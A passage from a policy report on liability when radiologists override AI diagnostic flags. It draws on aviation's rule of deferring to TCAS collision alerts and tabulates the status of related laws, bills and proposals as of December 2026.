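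The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of the warning equipment. German investigators also found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. American regulations also expressly allow pilots to depart from a controller's clearance in response to a TCAS instruction, so doing so doesn't break the rule that pilots must obey the controller.

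This rule did for pilots roughly what a safe harbour would do for radiologists, because it settled in advance what they should do when two sources disagree. It also shows that mandatory deference can be sensible, but three features of TCAS make deference safer than it would be with a bleed detector. The systems on the two planes coordinate, so that one climbs while the other descends, and a crew that ignores its instruction defeats the purpose. The pilots have only seconds to act, while a radiologist can often spend a few minutes getting a second opinion. And an unnecessary climb usually does little harm beyond wasting some fuel, whereas withholding t-PA unnecessarily can leave a patient without the use of an arm.

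A closer medical equivalent would be a rule that an unresolved flag always triggers a quick second reading if someone is available. It would be as clear as the TCAS rule without requiring anyone to accept a false flag. It would also need an exception, like the one pilots have, for cases where waiting is more dangerous than deciding alone.

### What has become law

No American state or European country appears to have enacted a law that specifically protects professionals from patients' claims over wrongly overriding AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many American states had introduced bills in 2026 on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed by mid-year.

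| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a patient's claim over a wrong override |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on the defence that AI caused the harm autonomously | In force | None, because the AI was right |
| Texas safe harbour for following the NIST framework | In force | None, because it covers state penalties |
| California's AB 2575 | Vetoed | It would have left the claim in place |
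| Federal Right to Override Act | Introduced in October 2025, no recorded progress | It would leave the claim in place |
| AMA's liability shield | AMA policy, seeking legislation | Probably none |
| Safe harbour for recorded reasons | Only an idea | It could defeat the claim against the radiologist |
| Htin's three duties | Academic proposal | The hospital might share the liability |
| Shared enterprise liability | Academic proposal | The enterprise would pay without proof of fault |
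| Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | Test under way | Nobody checks each case, so there is no override |
| UK's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, full implementation planned for late 2027 | None, because it covers only vehicles |

Htin presents the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act as a safe harbour from liability for developers, but its safe harbour doesn't protect anyone from a patient's negligence claim. This is because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives individuals no right to sue.

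California's ban applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which could include the radiologist as well as the software company. A radiologist who accepts a false flag from the AI therefore can't escape liability by arguing that it acted on its own, though they can still argue that relying on it was reasonable. The federal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.
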